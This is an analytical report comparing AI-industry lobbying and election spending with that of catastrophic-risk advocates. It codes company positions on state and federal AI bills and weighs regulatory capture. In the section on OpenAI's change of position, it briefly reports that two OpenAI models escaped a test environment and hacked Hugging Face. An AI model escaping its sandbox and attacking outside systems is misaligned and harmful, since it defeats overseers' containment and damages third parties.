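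LobbyControl argues that companies under-report and that its totals are probably too low, but the corrections that followed its own complaint mostly reduced reported spending. After LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory reported suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff investigated, and the resulting changes came to €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of that was spending that companies had left out. The rest came from entries that had been too high or that disappeared from the register. Entries chosen because they looked suspicious may not be typical, but they show that overstatement can be a large problem too. LobbyControl therefore excluded 16 implausibly high entries from its 2026 analysis.

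Some of the growth in Brussels lobbying may also come from better registration. New transparency requirements largely explain why 4,112 organizations joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*. The rise among the largest companies is more convincing evidence of real growth. Amazon, for example, was already on the register in 2020, when it declared €1.75 million.

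No one can calculate a similar total for risk advocates, because nonprofits have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. They declare their total budget and main funders instead. Staff numbers and meetings allow a rough comparison. In September 2024, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had four people doing the work of two full-time lobbyists and had held seven high-level meetings with the European Commission, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. Large technology companies together averaged more than one meeting a day with Commission officials in 2025. Other nonprofits also lobby on AI in Brussels, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, though surely still large.

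Companies also far outnumbered civil society organizations at official workshops. The Commission held five workshops to test its ideas for the Digital Omnibus, a package that changes the EU's AI Act and privacy rules. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, including 114 companies and nine civil society organizations. The Commission had a reason to invite companies, because it was asking how the rules they must follow worked in practice, but that doesn't explain why so few others took part.

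### The United Kingdom

The UK has no spending figures to compare. Its register covers only consultants who lobby a minister or permanent secretary (a department's most senior civil servant) for a client. It had 283 entries in early 2026, and estimates suggest it captures at most 4% of lobbying, according to City AM's *Mandelson scandal proves it's time to rewrite lobbying rules*.

An AI company's or nonprofit's own staff can therefore meet ministers without registering. A consultant who lobbies only backbench members of Parliament doesn't have to register either. Ministers' departments publish some records of meetings, but Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* describes the information as spread across dozens of websites and hundreds of spreadsheets.

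In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, called the system "wholly inadequate." It recommended that in-house lobbyists register too, and that departments disclose more about meetings with special advisers and messages on services such as WhatsApp. Those changes would show who had met whom, but perhaps not how much anyone spent. The reforms were still unfinished in late November, as the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (Geoghegan, 2026).

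### Which side do the gaps hide more of?

In dollars, federal lobbying reports almost certainly leave out more of the industry's influence than of risk advocates'. Meta's spending in California in 2025 was about ten times the highest estimate of ARI's federal lobbying over roughly two years. No risk advocate is known to have spent close to Meta's amount in a single state.

Federal lobbying reports may well leave out a larger share of risk advocates' effort than of the AI industry's. Federal lobbying made up about two fifths of Meta's combined spending on federal lobbying, California politics and EU lobbying. Lobbying of every kind made up only about a fifth of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's spending in 2024. Much of risk advocates' work is educational, such as briefing journalists or publishing research, and they don't have to report it as lobbying.

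Counting this other spending can therefore widen the gap in dollars while narrowing the ratio. Meta spent about 52 times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2024. If Meta's total includes California and Brussels and the fund's includes its whole budget, the ratio falls to about 28, but the difference grows from $26 million to roughly $65 million. The lower ratio understates Meta's lead because it counts even the fund's legal bills as influence spending and omits Meta's advertising and gifts to think tanks, which nobody outside the company can add up.

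## Which company lobbying opposes catastrophic-risk measures, and which supports them?

Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly opposed state laws on catastrophic AI risk, either directly or through trade groups. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. OpenAI lobbied against California's bills in 2024 and 2025, then backed several state laws in 2026. Almost none of this appears in the companies' lobbying reports, which list bills and issues but seldom the company's position on them.

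### Why spending doesn't equal opposition

Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for strict controls on chip sales to China in a January 2025 essay. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models. The company may therefore have been lobbying for controls on chips and against those on its models, with both listed as "export controls" on its lobbying form.

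Nvidia opposes limits on selling the chips it makes. One of its outside lobbying firms described its work only as issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). A total of all lobbying spending on chip exports would include both Nvidia's money and Anthropic's.

Some companies favor more oversight, according to a POGO article, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Some of the money is also spent on other issues. Anthropic, for example, also lobbied on military procurement, AI in health care and funding for an Energy Department program.

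### A method for coding positions

A reader who wants to know which side a company is on can build a record of what it asked for:

1. Choose measures that bear on catastrophic risk, and decide in advance whether each one would strengthen or weaken protection.
2. Find the company's letters, testimony, endorsements and any position it registered with the legislature.
3. Code each position as support, support if amended, neutral or oppose, and note the date and the version of the bill.
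4. List trade groups' positions separately, because a member may disagree with its association.
5. Keep public statements apart from private requests, such as draft text sent to legislators' offices.

The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the supporters and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among the opponents. Two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), took the position "oppose unless amended," which counts as opposition because they are against the bill as it stands. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after recent amendments, so a listed position may refer to an earlier version of the bill.

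There is much less evidence about companies' private lobbying than about their public positions. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against part of the EU's AI Act while apparently avoiding public opposition to it. Its author suspects that companies oppose regulation even more in private than in public. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it systematically because private lobbying usually comes to light through leaks or records requests.

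Careful coders can also disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic registered "support if amended" on SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, and later told the governor that the revised bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. The LessWrong post codes this as neutral, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as cautious support, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter of the bill, as support. Neutral seems closest to the letter's wording, though a governor looking for reasons to sign could have used the letter as an endorsement.

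The disagreement over OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to resolve. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom recommending that California avoid duplicating federal and European rules. The Future of Life Institute treats the letter as evidence of OpenAI's position on pre-emption and lists "no public stance" on SB 53, while the LessWrong post treats OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill. OpenAI is therefore better coded as opposing SB 53 in 2025.

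### Positions on five measures

The table applies the method to seven companies. "Groups" marks a position that only a company's trade associations took. In the pre-emption column, "support" means wanting federal law to override state AI laws. (A dash means that none of the sources named in this section gives a position.)

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal pre-emption | Chip export controls |
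|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then neutral | Support | No formal position | Oppose unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | Oppose in 2025, support in 2026 | Support by 2026 | Support, but backs state laws until Congress acts | – |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Groups: oppose unless amended | Groups: oppose | Support | – |
| Meta | Oppose | Neutral; groups: oppose unless amended | Groups: oppose | Support | – |
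| Microsoft | – | – | Groups: oppose | Support, through lobbyists | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | Oppose |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Oppose | – | Support, through Leading the Future | – |

Meta registered only "concerns" about SB 1047, but The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* lists it among the companies that lobbied against the bill, along with OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill was based on a fundamental misunderstanding of the industry, according to LAist (2024). Meta was milder about SB 53. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction while noting "areas for improvement."

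Anthropic took no formal position on New York's RAISE Act, but its policy head, Jack Clark, criticized it. The evidence that Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53 is one line in a newsletter, AiNews' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53*. That line is consistent with the firm's membership in the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill.

Trade groups matter most for companies that take few public positions themselves. The groups that opposed the RAISE Act included Tech:NYC, which represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. CCIA (2024) had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that states should regulate the uses of AI and not its development. A company can benefit from such a letter without signing it. But members do not always share their association's position. OpenAI is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, yet OpenAI now wants that law strengthened.

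The entries for Microsoft and Nvidia are mostly blank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has complained that the US regulates AI with no clear rules at all, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). That complaint is consistent with wanting either strict or permissive rules. Both companies' lobbying money should therefore count as unclassified on state safety laws, not as opposition by default. The export-control column relies on statements from 2025, so it is less current than the others.

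The Future of Life Institute's index is the main published attempt to track these positions over time. It covers nine AI developers, but not Microsoft, Nvidia or Andreessen Horowitz. A panel of seven experts grades each developer from A to F in six areas. In the area that includes policy, an A requires a company to advocate publicly for stronger safety standards, while an F means its messaging undermines regulation. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+.

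Those grades don't directly measure lobbying, because policy is only one of the ten indicators behind them. The institute is a risk advocate, and one panelist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53. The evidence the institute collected on each law is more useful than the grades, since readers can check it. One clear change since the previous winter's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), is that OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing Illinois's SB 315, which CCIA opposed.

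### OpenAI's change of position

The index only covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't reflect OpenAI's larger shift that summer. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53's reporting rules and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

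On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four more California bills. Three bear on catastrophic risk: two on independent assessors and auditors, and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The fourth protects children who use chatbots. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before.

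He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That may be true of 2026, but the statement omits that the company lobbied against SB 53 while legislators were considering it. Supporting a law after it passes helps its sponsors less than supporting it before the vote, though it still helps if someone later tries to repeal or override the law.

The four endorsements were more timely. All four bills had passed the legislature, but Newsom had yet to decide on them.

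OpenAI's record within 2026 is mixed too. In April it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The protection would apply only if developers had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill is also called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, so anyone classifying bills by title would count OpenAI's support as pro-safety. The reports might reduce risk, but weaker liability would probably reduce developers' incentive to prevent harm.

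A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as disagreeing with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. But Lehane says OpenAI has supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI supports the audits but objects to the schedule, or if it changed its position.

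### Anthropic as supporter and interested party

Anthropic helps fund Public First Action and also lobbies for its own business. Classifying each measure separately mostly distinguishes the two kinds of lobbying: its endorsement of SB 53 counts as support, and its lobbying on military procurement counts as neither support nor opposition. However, nobody can divide its spending between the two.

A leaked draft bill made Anthropic harder to classify as a supporter or opponent of catastrophic-risk measures. In June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic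 promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see it, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people in Washington read a draft bill as what its author is asking for. In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

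Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about how to code the draft. A congressional office can copy a draft straight into a bill, whatever its author would ideally prefer. The draft and any revised version should therefore each count as a private request, separate from Anthropic's public support for state laws.

In late October, soon after the leak, Anthropic urged Newsom to let the state seek court orders against seriously dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). This power would be stronger than any in SB 53's disclosure rules, and it would apply to Anthropic's own models. The timing suggests the company may also have wanted to repair its standing with safety advocates.

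### A federal law that cancels stronger state laws

A company that supports "federal AI safety legislation" may be supporting less regulation. For example, if Congress required AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but overrode every state law on the subject, most of what California and New York require would survive, but the independent audits in Illinois's SB 315 would disappear.

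It makes sense to compare a federal bill with the state laws it would replace rather than with no law, but those state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his "minimally burdensome" policy. If courts struck down the state audit requirements anyway, a modest federal law would be an improvement. The LessWrong post's author doubts that SB 53 or the RAISE Act does much to reduce risk, so on his view losing them would do little harm, although the experts he trusts are more optimistic about the laws.

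The two sides' stated positions on pre-emption are closer than their election spending suggests. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act. They differ on how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

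Pre-emption isn't always bad for safety. SB 53 overrides local rules on the most advanced AI models, and two risk advocates sponsored it.

### Lobbying on antitrust

Gold reported that AI companies also discussed antitrust in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. They say they want to cooperate on safety but fear that competition law forbids it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a bipartisan bill, introduced in July, that would protect such cooperation.

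The bill covers six kinds of risk, including AI that helps people make biological weapons and AI that humans can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could share information about these risks and, more controversially, agree to delay developing or releasing a model. Such agreements could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer to slow down.

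The same agreement could also help the companies' profits. If the leading developers all held back their next models, each could keep selling its current model without competing against a better one. Courts may treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without examining its effects, and Just Security acknowledges that a coordinated release could look like such an agreement.

The bill also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's model. Chinese developers have used it to copy American models. Stopping them could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would also protect American companies from cheaper competitors. The companies already share some information on distillation attempts that violate their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

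To guard against abuse, the bill would require a company to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks, and to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these terms, though its writers helped develop the proposal. The safeguards make the bill much easier to defend than a general exemption. Lobbying for this bill should count as support for a catastrophic-risk measure, but lobbying for the exemption without the safeguards should not. The word "antitrust" in a lobbying report could refer to either, or to an unrelated merger.

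### The industry's case for one national standard

OpenAI (2025) warned in its letter to Newsom that a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without making anyone safer. Companies also argue that conflicting rules would help China catch up. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) adds that states lack the classified information and technical staff to test the most capable models, and that a national law would give the US a basis for international standards.

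The argument about expertise is the strongest of these. A state agency can check whether a company has published a safety plan, but it can't easily judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But this supports federal testing, which Congress could fund without overriding any state law.

The patchwork argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general. Most of those 1,000 bills dealt with other subjects. State laws on the most advanced models are converging on a requirement to adopt and publish safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI itself now praises this convergence as "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt.

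Companies also say that small developers can't afford to comply with many sets of rules. But SB 53's main requirements apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

The companies' record also weakens their case. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in August 2025, when Congress had no national safety standard ready to replace them. A company that mainly wanted consistent rules would have had little reason to remove the state laws first. The companies' position now depends on what they would accept in a national law, and OpenAI's requests have become more demanding since August 2025.

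### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Some critics think AI companies support safety rules to keep out competitors. Economists call this a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how a large developer could lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power, both of which would cost a new entrant more relative to its size.

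AI regulation may be especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and companies know far more about it than regulators do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for advice. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further, arguing that companies don't need to capture rules they created. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has accused larger rivals of exaggerating existential risk to win rules that would lock out smaller companies. Mistral would benefit from lighter rules, so he may also be acting from self-interest.

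OpenAI's August request to California fits the theory fairly well. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Since it has already adopted them, it would lose little if the law required other developers to do the same. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might also be necessary.

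Open models, which anyone can download and modify, raise the same issue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about the most powerful ones, and critics such as Trump adviser David Sacks see the warnings as self-interested, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The two companies sell access to closed models, so they would gain from limits on open ones. That interest doesn't change the fact that a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

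OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although the bill's opponents called it a Trojan horse for the big AI companies. That opposition gives the bill's supporters a good reply to the broad charge of regulatory capture. The reply is weaker for the laws that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in 2026, and a better one there is that the rules exempt small developers. Lehane wants federal requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which would spare startups until they grew large enough to compete there.

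Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the US. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. Interviews with 17 people can't show how often capture happens, but they suggest that looking only for rules that protect incumbents from competitors would miss much of what the experts fear.

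One way to distinguish lobbying that supports catastrophic-risk measures from lobbying that opposes them is to ask whether a company supports rules that would place new burdens on it. Anthropic's proposal to let courts block risky models does well on this test, since a court could block Anthropic's own models. Its support for publishing safety plans is weaker evidence that it would accept new burdens, because it already published them, though a company can still be right to support a rule that adds no burden.

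## How large is the imbalance when like is compared with like?

In 2025 companies had roughly 84 to 250 times as many lobbyists working on AI as the risk advocates did. But by late June 2026 the committees that favor stricter AI rules had outspent their opponents in elections. Both comparisons are about as accurate as the public record allows. Several others give results between these two, and people could reasonably call any of them "the imbalance."

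| Comparison | Industry | Other side | Industry's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist-client relationships on AI, all companies, 2025 | 5,016 | 20–60 | 84–250 |
| The same, for six large technology firms and investors | 281 | 20–60 | 5–14 |
| All federal lobbying by eight large firms, 2025 | $83 million | $2–5 million | 17–42 |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 2025 | $11.0–11.5 million | $2–5 million | 2–6 |
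| Election money raised, according to the two main networks, by mid-2026 | $140 million | $80 million | 1.8 |
| Election spending to 9 July 2026, two main networks | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | 1.2 |
| Election spending to late June 2026, all committees | $22 million | $28 million | 0.8 |
| Lobbying firms' AI-related fees against all AI safety grants, 2025 | $130 million | $541 million | 0.2 |

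A multiple below 1 means that the other side had more.

### The risk advocates' lobbying total

The $2–5 million in the table is an estimate, because no one publishes a total for the risk advocates' federal lobbying. ARI accounts for the largest part. Legis1 puts ARI's lobbying at $2.81 million since April 2024, which is about $400,000 a quarter, or $1.6 million a year, if the total covers the seven quarters to the end of 2025. Legis1 may have counted $980,000 in outside fees twice. Without that amount, the figure is about $260,000 a quarter, or $1.0 million a year. The lower figure looks more likely, because ARI's own report for the third quarter of 2024 gives $230,000.

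Three other groups have published sums:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $0.5 million on lobbying in 2024, some of it perhaps in California.
- Encode AI reported $50,000 for one quarter of 2025, which makes $0.2 million a year.
- The American Security Fund paid its lobbying firm $30,000 in one quarter of 2025, or $0.12 million a year.

With ARI, these add up to between $1.9 million and $2.4 million, so the low estimate is $2 million.

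The high estimate includes six of the risk advocates described earlier that probably lobby Congress but have no published spending figure. If each spent $300,000, a guess that falls between Encode AI's spending and the Action Fund's, they would add $1.8 million. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund would add as much as $0.9 million at its 2026 rate. That brings the total to about $5 million.

### Working out the ratios

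The largest ratio compares people. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 5,016 corporate lobbyist-client relationships on AI in 2025. On the other side, reports from 2024 to 2026 name at least 20:

- two at Encode AI
- three at the Alliance for Secure AI Action
- two on ARI's staff, and two more at Neil Hill Global Strategies, a firm it hired in January 2026
- four working for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund
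- seven on the report signed by Jeffrey H. Starr, as many as Anthropic named in its own report for early 2026

The upper figure of 60 is a guess that allows for ARI's other three firms and for groups with no published count. Dividing 5,016 by 60 and by 20 gives about 84 and 250.

Most of those 5,016 relationships belong to companies that don't develop AI models. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures for Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Amazon (48), Google (45), Andreessen Horowitz (42) and Nvidia (28) add up to 281, which is 5 to 14 times the risk advocates' number. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the total a little.

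Eight firms spent $83 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 17 to 42 times the risk advocates' $2–5 million. OpenAI spent $3.0 million, Anthropic $3.0–3.5 million and Nvidia $5.0 million, which together is about two to six times the risk advocates' total.

Election spending is the closest comparison. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* labels each payment by side, so a $250,000 payment from American Mission in support of Clay Fuller, a House candidate in Georgia, counts as "pro-innovation." In April 2026 the pro-innovation side had spent 2.3 times as much as the other side, but by late June it was behind. Excluding the New York race in which Alex Bores ran, it was still ahead in June by about 1.6 to one. Leading the Future has a larger lead over Public First in money raised. Adding the $65 million that Meta reportedly put into its own committees would bring the industry's advantage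 to about 2.6 to one.

The last ratio reverses the imbalance. Clients paid lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, while funders gave about $541 million for AI safety. The $130 million leaves out companies' own lobbyists and advice that nobody has to disclose, such as the AI messaging work that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate does for TurbineOne, a defense company. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be less than the grants.

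### Unfair comparisons

The ratio of 17 to 42 compares companies' whole portfolios with groups that work mostly on AI. People often cite large totals in arguments about AI without this qualification. For example, *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026), an essay on how eight technology firms influence AI policy, cites the $71 million they spent in 2025, which includes ByteDance's lobbying over TikTok.

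Head counts have a similar problem. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, writes that more than one in four federal lobbyists "are now pushing AI-related agendas," but this includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single report. If each of the 3,570 AI lobbyists spent an hour a month on AI, they would work about 43,000 hours a year in total, the equivalent of 21 full-time people. If each spent a day a week on it, they would equal 714. The true figure must be well above 21, since some of these lobbyists work for AI developers, but nobody knows how far above. The figure of 20 to 60 for the risk advocates isn't a count of full-time staff either, because some of their outside lobbyists also have other clients.

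Comparing lobbying fees with safety grants is unfair in the other direction, because it overstates the safety groups' advocacy spending. Most of the $541 million funded research, including experiments and researchers' salaries, which may inform a law but isn't lobbying. If safety research counts as influence, the companies' own research should too, and they spend far more on it.

A better comparison uses only the share of grants that goes to direct advocacy. The best guess is 2.5%, or about $13.5 million in 2025, so the $130 million in fees was nearly ten times as much. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%, which would make the fees between 24 and 1.6 times as large. This comparison still somewhat overstates the industry's advantage, because the fees include money from record labels and other opponents of AI developers.

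Other unfair comparisons come from mixing stages, dates or sides:

- Money raised is not money spent. Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that major AI players were putting almost $200 million into super PAC operations. That is seven times the $28 million that pro-safety committees had spent by late June, but much of the $200 million was still unspent.
- Sums from different dates exaggerate the lead of whichever side reported later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO. A year at that rate would be $30 million, or 6 to 15 times the risk advocates' estimated total for 2025. But the risk advocates were growing too.
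- Some totals, such as the $180 million from Campaign Legal Center, put both sides' money together. Dividing that sum by Public First's budget would count Anthropic's gifts on both sides.

### Correcting one ratio

The 17-to-42 ratio can be corrected for these problems by limiting the comparison to one policy, such as a federal law that would override state AI laws without setting a rigorous safety standard of its own. Risk advocates generally oppose such a law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz favor federal pre-emption, and Tech Oversight lists Amazon among the companies pushing for a blanket version. Anthropic sides with the risk advocates, and excluding it lowers the eight firms' total from $83 million to about $80 million.

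Nvidia has no recorded position, and OpenAI's is mixed, though Tech Oversight lists it among the supporters of blanket pre-emption. The low case for the industry therefore leaves both firms out, and the high case includes them.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by companies that favor pre-emption | $72 million | $80 million |
| Share that concerns AI | 10%, or $7.2 million | 50%, or $40 million |
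| Share of that which bears on catastrophic risk | 10%, or $0.72 million | 50%, or $20 million |
| Risk advocates' lobbying | $5 million | $2 million |
| Share that bears on catastrophic risk | 80%, or $4 million | 50%, or $1 million |
| Anthropic's lobbying, added to the risk advocates' | Half of $3.5 million, or $1.75 million | None |
| Industry's multiple | 0.72 ÷ 5.75 = 0.13 | 20 ÷ 1 = 20 |

On this measure, the industry's effort could be anywhere from one-eighth to 20 times its opponents'. Either extreme is unlikely because it requires every assumption to favor the same side. At the midpoint of each range, the industry's effort is about twice its opponents'.

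The percentages are assumptions, and there is little evidence for them. In their 2025 reports, 55 of Meta's 89 lobbyists mentioned AI, and they worked on other subjects too, so 50% is probably too high for the share of lobbying devoted to AI across all the companies. But 10% seems low for companies that have invested so heavily in AI.

For the catastrophic-risk share, POGO cites the American Action Forum, a nonprofit that lists at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classifies about half of them as aimed at "mitigating harms." Many of those harms are not catastrophic, so 50% is again probably too high. Lobbying for pre-emption might be an exception, because it opposes state safety laws whether or not the company has catastrophic risk in mind.

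The figures for the risk advocates also need correcting, since these groups don't lobby only on catastrophic risk. At the end of 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI Action listed a bill on AI's effects on jobs alongside several on chips, and ARI has lobbied on the Take It Down Act, which concerns sexual imagery online.

The result depends much more on the topic shares than on how companies are sorted. Multiplied together, the topic shares range from 1% to 25% of the companies' lobbying, whereas leaving out Nvidia and OpenAI reduces the industry's total by only a tenth. Both cases exclude trade associations, and adding the ones that favor pre-emption would raise the industry's share somewhat.

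Sorting matters far more among the three AI-focused companies. If Anthropic's $3.0–3.5 million is counted on the risk advocates' side, OpenAI and Nvidia have $8 million against $5.0–8.5 million. Industry spending then falls from two to six times the advocates' to 0.9 to 1.6 times, before any correction for topic. On chip export controls, the comparison would be Nvidia's $5.0 million against the same $5.0–8.5 million, although Nvidia surely has allies among other chip companies. JBizNews' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on AI disasters in Illinois, so adding up their money would not measure either side of that fight.

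Correcting for topic can also understate a large company's lobbying capacity. A Meta lobbyist who has spent years talking to a senator's staff about taxes can raise an AI bill at the next meeting. If the bill nears a vote, Meta can move dozens of people onto it within days, while Encode AI had two lobbyists in total. The low case measures roughly what companies spend on AI lobbying in an ordinary year, which may be much less than they would spend to stop a bill they feared.

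### Which ratio to use

There are 84 to 250 corporate lobbyists for each one who works for a risk advocate. That is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whose views Congress hears on AI, but it covers business as a whole, including hospitals and retailers that may not care about rules for the most advanced models.

The 17-to-42 ratio is best for judging how much the largest companies could lobby in Washington if they made AI their priority. The two-to-six ratio shows how hard the AI-focused companies are already lobbying there, but it doesn't measure opposition to safety rules.

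For a candidate deciding whether to support an AI safety bill, the relevant comparison is election spending, where the two sides are close to even. The national total may still mislead her, because she needs to know what each network would spend in her own district, and most of the pro-safety money had gone to one race by June.

The grants ratio shows that people worried about AI have a lot of money to give, but it is a poor guide to how much of that money reaches legislators. Comparing the two sides' effort on a particular bill requires recalculating the corrected ratio for that bill. For pre-emption, the best estimate is a modest industry lead, but it is uncertain enough that the risk advocates and Anthropic could be ahead.

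## Does the side with more money usually win on policy?

Most research on American lobbying has found only a weak link between money and winning. In the study that tested this most directly, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues. Money seems to help more when a group is defending existing policy or when the other side has few resources.

### A study of 98 issues

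For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues that groups lobbied on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They asked lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on, so the sample includes obscure matters like Medicaid payments to social workers as well as trade with China. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

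Few earlier studies had taken a group's opponents into account. Baumgartner and colleagues added up the resources of everyone who wanted the same outcome and compared the sides. On the 64 issues where they could compare lobbying spending, the side that spent more won 52% of the time. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Neither result was statistically significant.

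It mattered much more whether a side wanted to keep the existing policy. After four years, nothing had changed on 58 of the 98 issues. Supporters of a new policy have to get officials' attention and then win at every stage, from committee to the president's signature, while opponents need to block it at only one.

Money made some difference once Baumgartner and colleagues controlled for other factors. The table gives their estimates of a side's chance of success after two years. A "poorer" side is at the 20th percentile for resources relative to its opponents, and a "richer" side is at the 80th. A side seeking change counts as successful even if it wins only modest change.

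| Side | Poorer | Richer | Administration not opposed | Administration opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

A poorer side defending existing policy was more than twice as likely to succeed as a richer side seeking change. For defenders, opposition from the president's administration mattered far more than having less money. After four years, the effect of money had weakened for defenders and fallen close to zero for challengers.

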